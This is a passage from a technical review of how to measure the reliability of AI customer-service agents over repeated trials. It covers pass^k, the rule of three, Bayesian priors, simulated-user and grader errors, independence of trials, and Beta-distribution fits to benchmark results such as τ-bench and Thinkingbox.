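More trials narrow the range less than one might expect. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 trials on each of 44 tasks in the Thinkingbox benchmark, but for any one of those tasks, the lower bound on p is 0.86 and the lower bound on pass^8 is 30%. Results on other tasks may justify more confidence, but only with an assumption about how similar the tasks are.

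### The rule of three

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate f when an evaluator has seen no failures. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n, and the 95% limit is the value of f for which

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so nf is about 3 and

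f ≈ 3/n.

If an agent breaks no rules in 100 trials, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate at about 3/100, or 3%. The approximation is cautious because it always overstates the exact limit, but only slightly unless the number of trials is very small.

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% limit on f | Rule of three | Lower bound on pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
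| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 78.7% |

The 3 in the 3/n rule depends on the confidence level. A 99% limit uses 4.6, and the modified Jeffreys interval, which allows a 2.5% error on each side, uses 3.7. The rule applies only when there were no failures. After one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

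The trials can come from different tasks, provided they are independent. If f varies between trials, n trials without a failure are less likely than if every trial had the average f, so 3/n is still a valid upper limit on the average. In the office-work experiment described earlier, 840 trials without any use of the forbidden tool give an upper limit of 0.36% on the average rate across that experiment's tasks and settings. The limit for any one task is much higher because each task accounts for only a few of the trials.

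### Predictions from a prior

The lower bound is the lowest value of p that could plausibly have produced the record. A company may instead want to know how likely the agent is to serve the next eight customers correctly, averaged over the possible values of p. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability but requires choosing a prior.

A *uniform* prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the trials. After 5 passes in 5 trials, the posterior is Beta(6, 1), which makes high values of p more likely than low ones and has a mean of 6/7, or 85.7%. In general, the posterior mean after c passes in n trials is (c + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as *Laplace's rule of succession*. It never gives exactly 0% or 100%.

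The probability of eight more successes follows by applying the rule one trial at a time. The chance that the next trial succeeds is 6/7. If it does, the record is 6 out of 6 and the chance for the following trial is 7/8, then 8/9, and so on up to 13/14. Multiplying the eight fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves

6/14 = 43%.

Raising the average of 85.7% to the power 8 would give only 29%, but that calculation ignores the uncertainty about p. The same trial results could come from a very reliable agent or a poor one, and the reliable agents produce most of the runs of eight successes. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the uniform prior gives a pass^8 of 17.0%, close to the plug-in estimate.

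The 43% figure is an average over a very wide range. Under the same posterior, pass^8 has a 95% probability of lying between 0.7% and 97%. This range is a *credible interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, it gives the probability that the unknown value lies within it, and that probability depends on the prior.

With five trials, the choice of prior has a large effect on the prediction.

| Prior | Predicted pass^8 after 5 of 5 |
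|---|---|
| Uniform, plus ten trials of an earlier version with 8 successes | 28% |
| Uniform | 43% |
| Every value of pass^8 equally likely | 62% |
| Jeffreys | 63% |
| Uniform, plus 100 trials of an earlier version with 99 successes | 86% |
| Even chance that the agent never fails on this task, otherwise uniform | 92% |

The uniform prior on p is less neutral than it sounds, because it implies only an 8% chance, before any trials, that pass^8 exceeds 50%. A prior that treats every value of pass^8 as equally likely could just as reasonably be called neutral, and it gives an estimate for pass^8 of 62% instead of 43% after five passes. The last prior in the table is also defensible, since an agent may well handle a simple request correctly every time. Five passes can't show which of these priors is right.

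The choice of prior matters less as trials accumulate. After 100 passes out of 100, the predicted pass^8 is 92.7% under the uniform prior and 96.2% under the Jeffreys prior. A report that gives a Bayesian figure from a handful of trials should state the prior and show the result under at least one other.

### Bayesian evaluation in *Don't Pass@k*

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR 2026 paper, proposes replacing pass@k and plain average accuracy with posterior estimates. According to its project page, the work began when the team ranked eleven models after eight trials and the order changed after one more. The order changed again at 16 trials, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it was still unsettled at 80.

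Their method, Bayes@N, gives each question its own uniform prior and updates it with that question's results. For graded outcomes, such as correct, partly correct and refused, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta distribution. A customer-service evaluator could use this to separate a trial that broke a rule from one that merely failed to finish the task. The score for a benchmark is the average of the posterior means, with a standard deviation from an exact formula. For a single task graded pass or fail, writing m for the posterior mean (c + 1)/(n + 2), the standard deviation is

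√(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

After 5 passes out of 5, the beta distribution has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, whereas the Wald formula gives a standard error of zero. For a single task, an evaluator should take the interval from the beta distribution itself, because adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives an upper end above 1. Hariri and colleagues use this normal approximation only for benchmarks with many questions.

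With a uniform prior, Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, because it moves each model's average towards one half by the same rule. Its advantage over pass@k in ranking models therefore comes from using the average. The Bayesian part adds a measure of uncertainty.

Hariri and colleagues tested the ranking on four sets of mathematics competition problems with 80 trials per question, and treated the order after all 80 trials as the reference. Bayes@N settled on the reference order after an average of 44 trials on one set and 27 on another, compared with about 70 and 49 for pass@k. With 20 models instead of 11, none of the four rankings settled within 80 trials. They also simulated two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 trials per question, the models came out in the right order 84% of the time, and it took about 199 trials to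 reach 95% confidence.

In these tests, pass^k also approached the reference order more slowly, but the reference was itself a ranking by average accuracy, which suits a comparison of mathematical ability better than one of consistency. By average accuracy, an agent that succeeds 55% of the time on every task ranks above the earlier example of an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, even though the first agent's pass^8 is 0.8% and the second's is 50%. More trials would make both rankings more certain but would not make them agree.

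The paper recommends declaring one model better than another only if their credible intervals do not overlap. It also gives a second test, which divides the difference in scores by the standard deviation of that difference and requires a result of at least 1.645. The first test is stricter when it uses 95% intervals. For two models with equal uncertainty, it requires a gap of 3.9 standard deviations of one model's score, while the second requires 2.3.

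In a simulation of eight models and their updated versions, Hariri and colleagues also tried priors built from the earlier version's results. These priors improved the ranking when there were only a few new trials. A prior containing 16 earlier trials per question began to do harm as new trials accumulated, because the old version's results outweighed the new version's. The researchers leave the right amount of prior data to future work. Because evaluators could pick priors to exaggerate performance, they ask anyone who uses their own prior to document it.

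## Where differences between trials come from: agent, simulated user and grader

The formulas for pass^k assume that trials of a task are independent and have the same probability of success. Each trial's outcome depends on a language model that runs the agent, a second model that plays the customer, and a program or model that grades the result. Variation in any of the three can turn a success into a failure, and adding trials averages out only some of it.

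The tools in τ-bench add no variation, because they are ordinary programs that return the same output for the same input. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated user's to 1, so the only deliberate randomness in their tests came from the user's wording. The agent still added some randomness, because temperature 0 does not make a model's output repeatable.

### Randomness in the agent

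Each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model samples changes the probabilities of later tokens, so one different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call and a different outcome.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this effect on coding problems. They combined three models, two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results) and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each one ten times on 500 problems. The agents did not talk to a simulated user. Every run of a problem began with the same written report, and automated tests graded the solution.

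The reported spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs. The standard deviation of a run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Chance alone could produce a spread of this size. If an agent solved each of 500 problems with probability 34.4%, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or less if some problems were much easier than others. The configuration that averaged 34.4% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

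Results vary much more on individual problems than in scores averaged over 500 problems. In that configuration, pass^5 was 15.5% and pass@5 was 52.9%. The difference means that, on average, five runs would include both successes and failures on about 37% of problems.

An agent's scores can vary even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token and so produce the same output. One configuration scored from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs at that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute this to the way servers run models. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes.

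Lowering the temperature delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it. For one agent, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in runs of this length. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

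Testing at temperature 0 can also change the success rate. One model solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another did equally well at both settings. The standard deviation between runs did not fall at temperature 0 in any configuration. If an agent will run at a higher temperature, an evaluator who tests it at temperature 0 may therefore measure the wrong p without reducing the noise.

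These figures probably do not apply directly to customer service, where the agent's wording also affects what the customer writes next. The study also excluded agents that summarise their own history during long runs, as many commercial systems do.

### Mistakes by the simulated customer

A simulated user varies its wording from trial to trial, which is useful, but it also makes mistakes. In one τ-bench trial, the simulated customer approved a lamp the agent recommended, without checking whether it had the right features. The grader counted the trial as a failure.

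Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who built the successor benchmark τ²-bench, had two people review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. Critical mistakes, meaning those that prevented the agent from completing the task, occurred in 13% of airline and 12% of retail conversations.

Later studies used language models to find these mistakes. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated τ²-bench into five languages used in Southeast Asia and compared the results with those from the English original. *J-tau* (2026) is a Japanese version whose developers tested several models as simulated users before choosing one.

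| Test | Who judged | Conversations with any user mistake | With a critical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | People | 47% | 13% |
| τ²-bench, retail | People | 40% | 12% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | People | 16% | 6% |
| SEATauBench, English | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | not given here | 21% |
| SEATauBench, other languages | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | not given here | 22% to 31% |
| J-tau, one agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.8% | 23.9% |

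The studies used different simulators and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. The simulator in the J-tau row made the fewest mistakes of the candidates, but it still made a critical mistake in almost a quarter of its conversations with that agent.

The telecom tasks have a lower mistake rate because the simulated customer operates a mock phone. When the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer calls a tool that does it, and the software determines what appears on the screen, so the customer has less to make up. The drop in the overall mistake rate is large, but the drop in critical mistakes, from 6 of 50 retail conversations to 3 of 50 telecom conversations, could easily be chance.

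Critical mistakes by the simulated user or grader limit how high pass^k can be. Suppose the agent is perfect, but such mistakes cause a random 13% of trials to fail. The agent then passes 87% of trials, and its pass^8 is 0.87^8, or 33%. If the mistakes instead always occur on the same 13% of tasks, its average pass^8 is 87%. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how common the mistakes are and how they are distributed across tasks.

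Discarding trials spoiled by the simulated user's mistakes can hide the agent's part in a failure. For example, a confusing question from the agent can lead a simulated customer to give the wrong order number. Reporting the score both with and without these trials shows how much discarding them affects the result.

### Bias that more trials do not remove

Chance differences in a simulated customer's wording average out over many trials. But if the simulator is always easier to deal with than real people, the results are biased, and running more trials does not reduce that bias.

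*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o attempted the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench three times with each customer model.

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
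| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

The largest gap is 8.9 points, about three times its standard error. It is unlikely to be due to chance, although three runs give only a rough standard error and this is the most extreme of six possible comparisons. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the newer Claude model was better at role-playing or had seen the benchmark's tasks during training.

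Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 models simulating the customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Simulated users were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a short message in 1.0% of its turns as the simulated user, compared with 29.0% for people, and used polite language in 49.0%, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers before the agent asked, and they complained less when something went wrong.

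Part of the measured difference between simulators and people is due to chance. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. Separate batches of human customers differed from one another by 8.1 points on average. The difference from people was only slightly larger when GPT-4o played the customer (9.6 points), but it was 17.2 points with GPT-5.1.

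The effect on pass^8 can be large. Suppose a simulator raises an agent's success rate on a task from 64% with real users to 78%, about the largest gap in the study. Pass^8 then rises from 2.8% to 13.7%. With 10 trials, the standard error of the success rate is 13 points, roughly the same size as the bias. With 1,000 trials it is 1.3 points, but the estimate is still 14 points too high on average.

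The bias can also work against the agent. Four models trained specifically to imitate people all gave success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think these models were too weak to follow the task instructions, so the agent failed for reasons that were not its fault.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation made some hard tasks look harder than they were. They selected three retail tasks for each possible number of successes in five simulated trials, from 0 to 5, and recruited people to play the customers. With customers in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated trials, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three.

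The first of these results is partly a selection effect. An agent can easily fail all five trials of a task on which its true p is 20% or 30%, so a second set of simulated trials would probably also have scored above zero. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

Better instructions may not fix the simulator's bias. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Using several simulators shows how much a score depends on which one is used, but it cannot remove a bias they all share, such as excessive politeness.

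### Separating the customer's effect from the agent's

An agent's failures may come from particular customers or from chance in the agent's own output. To tell these apart, an evaluator can write several user scripts for each task and run the agent several times on each script. A user script fixes everything about the customer that the evaluator can control, such as the opening message, the personality, and the order in which the customer reveals facts. It cannot fix every word, because the customer's replies depend on the agent's questions, so the remaining differences in wording count as variation between reruns.

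The simulated user's wording and personality both seem to matter. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded requests with synonyms, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, without changing the correct result. The pass rate of agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, though the test had only 20 tasks, with two runs in each condition.

Barres and colleagues had some simulated telecom customers act as an office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and others as a retired librarian who finds them overwhelming. Agents tended to do better with the administrator, but each task used only one personality, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Running every personality on every task would remove that problem.

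The split uses a standard result about variance. For a single task, let p_s be the agent's success probability with script s, and let p be the average of p_s over all scripts. The variance of one trial with a randomly chosen script is p(1 − p), which has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of p_s between scripts + average of p_s(1 − p_s) within scripts.

The first part is the *script variance* and the second is the *rerun variance*. The three invented agents below all succeed in 80% of trials overall, but with very different mixtures of the two.

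| Agent | Share of variance due to scripts | Average pass^8, one frozen script per task | Average pass^8, new script for each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds with 80% of scripts, never with the rest | 100% | 80% | 17% |
| Succeeds 95% of the time with 80% of scripts, 20% with the rest | 56% | 53% | 17% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time with every script | 0% | 17% | 17% |

For the first agent, suppose the evaluator freezes one script for each task and repeats it eight times. The agent passes all eight trials on the roughly 80% of tasks whose script always works and fails all eight on the rest, so the average pass^8 is about 80%. If the evaluator instead draws a new script for every trial, each trial succeeds independently with probability 0.8, and pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 17%.

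The first figure is the chance that an agent succeeds eight times with a customer who behaves the same way each time. The second is the chance that eight different customers with the same request all get the right result, which is usually what a company wants to know. A frozen script is still useful to a developer, because a failure that happens every time is easier to find and fix.

Suppose the evaluator runs S scripts with R reruns each. The variance of the average success rate is

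script variance / S + rerun variance / (S × R).

For a given total number of trials, the standard error is smallest when every trial has its own script. With ten trials of the first agent in the table, ten different scripts give a standard error of 13 percentage points, while two scripts run five times each give 28. The reruns add no information because this agent always repeats its first result on a script. To estimate p, an evaluator should use a new script for each trial. But measuring the two kinds of variance separately requires at least two runs of each script.

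The evaluator calculates the success rate r for each script over its R runs. To estimate the rerun variance, the evaluator averages r(1 − r) over the scripts and multiplies the result by R/(R − 1). To estimate the script variance, the evaluator subtracts 1/R of the rerun variance from the sample variance of the success rates.

Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 trials, two on each of five scripts. If both failures came from the same script, the scripts' pass rates are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The estimated rerun variance is 0 and the estimated script variance is 0.20, so the script appears to explain all the variation. If the failures came from two different scripts, the pass rates are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimated rerun variance is then 0.20, and the estimated script variance is slightly negative, which evaluators treat as zero.

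Ten trials are not enough to choose between these explanations. Even if the script had no effect, two failures placed at random among ten trials would share a script one time in nine. Evaluators need to average the variance estimates over many tasks to draw a conclusion.

### What independent trials require

The formulas for pass^k assume that trials are independent and have a constant probability p of passing. A task can fail repeatedly without violating this assumption, because independent trials with p = 0.05 will fail often.

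Trials that share a random seed may not be independent. If the test software resets the random-number generator to the same seed, the number that determines its sequence, before each trial, the models may repeat the same choices. In the extreme case, all eight trials are identical, and an agent with p = 0.8 on every task gets an average pass^8 of 80% instead of the 17% expected from independent trials.

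A cache that stores a model's replies causes a similar problem. If every trial opens with the same customer message, the agent's first prompt is also the same, so the cache returns the same first reply. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverge within the first few dozen tokens, so such a cache may remove an important source of variation. Caches that save only the model's intermediate calculations are less of a concern, because the model still generates a new reply.

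Data left over from earlier trials can make an agent look worse than it is. In τ-bench's online shop, a customer can return items from a delivered order only once. If the test software does not restore the database between trials, a correct return in the first trial makes the same return impossible in later ones, so even a perfect agent would succeed in only one of ten trials.

Tool failures can make trials dependent, but faults that affect each call separately lower the pass probability p and leave the trials independent. Gupta made tools time out, refuse requests or return incomplete data at random. When roughly one call in five or six had a fault, a simple agent's pass rate fell by 7.5%, and the agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met.

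An outage that lasts an hour affects every trial in that hour. Suppose an otherwise perfect agent fails every trial in a session with an outage, and 5% of test sessions have one. Its pass^8 is 95% if all eight trials of a task are in one session, but 66% if each is in a different session. If the model provider updates the model during a test, a similar problem arises, because p may change between the first trial and the last.

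Evaluators can check their records for some of these problems. Identical conversations suggest a shared seed or a cache. If the agent's average success rate over all tasks is clearly higher on first trials than on later ones, the software may not be resetting the database. Trials are more likely to be independent if evaluators restore the database, use new seeds, turn off reply caches and spread the trials over several days.

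### Errors in grading

The grader can also be wrong. Suppose an agent handles a task correctly every time, but the grader fails 2% of correct trials at random. Each trial passes with probability 0.98, so pass^8 is

0.98^8 = 85%.

If a grader wrongly fails 2% of compliant trials, the agent's measured pass^8 cannot exceed 85%, however well the agent follows its policy. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but does not raise this ceiling. The ceiling falls as k grows, to 67% for pass^20 and 13% for pass^100. An agent with p = 0.99 has a true pass^8 of 92%, but its measured pass^8 with this grader would be 79%.

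Graders can also pass trials that should fail. If a grader wrongly fails a share a of correct trials and wrongly passes a share b of incorrect ones, the observed success rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Grader errors that fail correct trials matter most for a good agent, because nearly all its trials are correct. For a weak agent, errors that pass incorrect trials can matter more. With p = 0.8, a grader that passes 10% of incorrect trials and makes no other mistakes raises the measured pass^8 from 17% to 20%.

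Grader errors matter more when violations are rare. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of conversations and the grader wrongly reports a violation in 2% of clean ones, the measured violation rate is about 2.1%. More than nine in ten reported violations are then false alarms, so someone should read each flagged conversation before drawing conclusions about the agent.

An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the formula for p:

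p = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

To estimate a and b, people must review a sample of the grader's decisions, and a small sample leaves both estimates very uncertain. If reviewers find that the grader wrongly failed 2 of 100 correct trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for a runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. The ceiling on pass^8 could then be anywhere from 56% to 98%.

These calculations assume that the grader's errors occur at random. But a program that compares databases makes the same mistake every time it grades the same final state. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of tasks, a perfect agent always fails those tasks and passes the others, so its average pass^k is 98% for every k. A language model that grades conversations can make both random and consistent errors. Grading each saved conversation several times reveals the random errors without new trials, but not the consistent ones.

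Zhou and colleagues compared τ-bench's automatic grades with the opinions of the people who had played the customers. Those people considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. These percentages don't directly estimate a and b, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, or unhappy with a refusal that the policy requires. The study also used the original version of τ-bench, whose answer keys contain known errors. To measure the grader's error rate, reviewers would need to check each conversation against the policy.

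## How success falls as repetitions increase

Plotting pass^k against k gives a *reliability curve*. It starts at the average success rate at k = 1 and cannot rise, because each extra trial is another chance to fail. How fast it falls depends on how the agent's failures are spread over the tasks.

If an agent had the same success probability p on every task, each further trial would multiply pass^k by p. For gpt-4o, which succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials in τ-bench, pass^8 would be 0.612^8, or 2.0%. Yao and colleagues measured nearly 25%. The measured value is higher because p varies from task to task and pass^k is the average of p^k across tasks. As k grows, the tasks that the agent almost always solves keep the average up, while the others contribute almost nothing.

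Two agents that each succeed in 80% of single trials can have very different pass^8. If an agent has p = 0.8 on every task, its pass^8 is 17%. If it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^k is 80% for every k. Any other agent with an 80% average has a curve between these two. Its pass^k is at least 0.8^k because of Jensen's inequality, which also makes the plug-in estimate too high, and at most 80% because p^k is never larger than p.

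The drop from k = 1 to k = 2 already shows how much the tasks differ:

variance of p between tasks = pass^2 − (pass^1)².

The variance is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 for the agent with p = 0.8 on every task and 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for the all-or-nothing agent, which is the largest variance possible with an average of 0.8. Two trials per task can therefore reveal differences between tasks on a large benchmark, even though they give very little information about any one task.

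Reliability curves also flatten as k grows. The ratio of pass^(k+1) to pass^k is the chance that an agent will pass another trial of a randomly chosen task after passing the first k. Long streaks happen mostly on easy tasks, so this chance rises as k grows. The curve eventually levels off at the share of tasks that the agent never fails.

Differences between tasks can lift the curve above p^k even when trials are independent, so a curve above p^k does not show that trials of a task influence one another. An evaluator can also mistake dependence between trials for a difference between tasks. If an outage makes all eight trials of a task fail, the results look just like those of a task the agent can't do. Success counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an evaluator has to repeat some tasks in a different session.

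### Modelling the differences with a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution, used earlier to describe uncertainty about p on one task, can also describe how p varies across the tasks of a benchmark. Its density at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are large, most tasks have a p close to the mean. When both are below 1, the density is U-shaped, so many tasks are almost always or almost never solved, and fewer lie in between.

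Under this model, an agent that has passed k trials in a row on a task passes the next with probability (a + k)/(a + b + k). Multiplying these chances together gives

pass^k = [a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + k − 1)].

The values a ≈ 0.86 and b ≈ 0.54 reproduce both of gpt-4o's retail figures, the 61.2% average and the 24.9% pass^8. Yao and colleagues did not make this fit, which is arithmetic on the published numbers. The fitted distribution of p is a lopsided U, with p above 0.9 on about 26% of tasks, below 0.1 on about 8%, and spread thinly between for the rest. Under this fit, the chance of another success on a task is 77% after one success and 94% after seven in a row.

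A Beta distribution has two parameters, so it was bound to fit two numbers, and the match is no evidence that the U-shape is right. Yao and colleagues also report pass^8 only approximately, as below 25% in one place and about 25% in another. Very different distributions match the same two figures. If gpt-4o always succeeded on 24.7% of the tasks and succeeded 48.5% of the time on each of the others, the curve would start and end at the same points, but no task would have a p near zero.

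| Assumption about p | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on every task | 61.2% | 37.5% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Beta distribution, a ≈ 0.86, b ≈ 0.54 | 61.2% | 47.3% | 34.9% | 24.9% |
| Two groups of tasks | 61.2% | 42.4% | 28.8% | 24.9% |

The two fitted curves differ by six points at k = 4 and diverge again beyond k = 8, so the choice of curve affects any estimate for more trials than were run.

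The two figures show that p varies a great deal between tasks. More direct evidence comes from the repeated runs Yao and colleagues used to check their retail tasks, where success rates varied widely. A task with a faulty answer key looks the same in such results as one that is too hard, so in any U-shaped distribution of p, some of the tasks near zero may be there because of errors in the benchmark.

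### Thinkingbox: 20 trials on each of 507 tasks

Twenty trials per task give a much better view of the curve than eight. For the Thinkingbox benchmark, Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 trials per model. The tasks come from five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of an online bank and a consulting firm. They based the tasks on confidential support cases from real businesses and replaced every record with a made-up one. The agent works under a written policy that ranges from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the hotel firm.

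The customer's opening message is the same in every trial. After that, GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer for up to ten replies, with instructions to stay cooperative and use only the facts supplied. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final database and fails the trial if any change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply. The other 477 tasks don't check what the agent told the customer, so an agent could make the right refund, misstate the amount and still pass.

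The table shows the seven models with the highest single-trial success, with each model's rank among all 18 in brackets. It gives the share of tasks that each model passed in all 20 trials, calculated from the paper's task counts. It omits the published pass^20 values because most of them use the biased plug-in formula.

| Model | Single-trial success | Passed all 20 trials | Passed at least once | Tasks with mixed results |
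|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% (1) | 47.5% (1) | 79.1% (9) | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% (2) | 25.2% (3) | 91.1% (2) | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% (3) | 16.2% (5) | 86.8% (5) | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% (4) | 20.1% (4) | 88.6% (4) | 347 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% (5) | 45.6% (2) | 71.0% (11) | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% (6) | 13.4% (7) | 93.9% (1) | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% (7) | 7.5% (9) | 89.3% (3) | 415 |

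These figures come from the latest version of the paper, in which some numbers are still inconsistent. The main table gives a success rate of 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is not among the seven, but the failure rates by company elsewhere in the paper imply about 38%.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than a point in single-trial success rate, a gap too small to be meaningful. But Astra passed every trial on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. It also failed every trial on 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. On tasks with mixed results, the models had similar success rates, about 50% for Astra and 55% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 had three times as many of these tasks.

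Either model would fail on a randomly chosen request about 42% of the time. But a company could avoid more of Astra's failures by having human staff take the 147 kinds of request that Astra never completed. Astra would then succeed in 82% of the remaining trials. Doing the same with the 31 tasks that Kimi-K3 never completed would raise its success rate only to 61%. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice where software can check several attempts and keep a good one.

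Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks, so a model can solve at least 116 of the 147 that Astra failed. Flaws in the benchmark therefore don't explain most of Astra's failures. A single hard domain doesn't explain them either. Astra's success rate ranged from 47% on car insurance to 72% in the online shop, but if Astra had succeeded on every task at its domain's average rate, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Nearly all of the variation in p is between tasks in the same domain.

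The counts also allow a test of the Beta distribution on data not used to fit it. For each model, a Beta distribution fitted to the single-trial success rate and the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials predicts the number of tasks never passed.

| Model | Never passed, predicted by the Beta fit | Never passed, observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 29 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 106 |
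| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 45 |

The prediction is nearly exact for Astra and Kimi-K3, even though the curve has only two parameters. For the other two models it is too low by about 20 tasks. One likely reason is that a Beta distribution cannot place a positive share of tasks at exactly p = 0. If an agent misreads a rule the same way every time, every task that depends on that rule fails in all 20 trials.

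### Longer tasks

p also varies with the length of the task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-source models three times on each of 396 tasks, from jobs that take a person under five minutes to jobs that take more than two hours. Their "Reliability Decay Curve" differs from the curve discussed here because it plots pass^k against task length, with k fixed at 3.

The effect of task length depended on the kind of work. Scores, which gave partial credit for finished steps, fell from 0.90 at the shortest length to 0.44 at the longest for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document-processing tasks.

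Khanal and colleagues also divide the variance of success rates among tasks of 30 to 120 minutes by the variance among tasks under five minutes. The strongest models had ratios of at least 2.37 and the middling ones 1.26 or less, and they interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability. That makes sense, because a model that fails almost every long task has success rates near zero on all of them, which leaves hardly any variance. But the ratio reflects differences among tasks more than variation between runs of the same task. With three runs per task, it also includes a good deal of chance.

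### Other measures of consistency

Three single-number measures of consistency are in common use or easy to compute from published results. The simplest is the share of tasks passed in all n trials, used in the Thinkingbox table above. Because it estimates pass^n, it falls as n rises even though the agent has not changed, so it can't be interpreted without n. On the Beta fit for gpt-4o, the expected share is 40% with three trials per task and 25% with eight.

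A ratio shows how much of an agent's success survives repetition:

retention = pass^k / pass^1.

Retention at k is the chance that, after one success on a task, the agent succeeds in k − 1 further trials of that task. Of the two agents with 80% success, the one with p = 0.8 on every task has 21% retention at k = 8, and the all-or-nothing agent has 100%. In Thinkingbox, retention at k = 20 is 78% for GPT-6 Astra, 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 23% for Kimi-K3. Astra's retention is higher than Opus 5's, although Opus 5 passed more tasks in all 20 trials, because Astra's single-trial success rate is lower. An agent that solved only one task in a hundred, but solved it every time, would have 100% retention.

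A reliable estimate of retention, the ratio of pass^8 to pass^1, requires many tasks. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials of a single task, its estimated retention is 2.8% using the unbiased estimate of pass^8 and 21% using the plug-in estimate. If the agent fails every trial, retention is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that would separate consistency from success altogether. Their *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of

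(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the observed success rate c/n. The score for a task is 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. For 8 successes in 10 trials it is 0.6², or 0.36. The same quantity has a simpler reading: it is twice the probability that two runs of the task give the same result, minus one.

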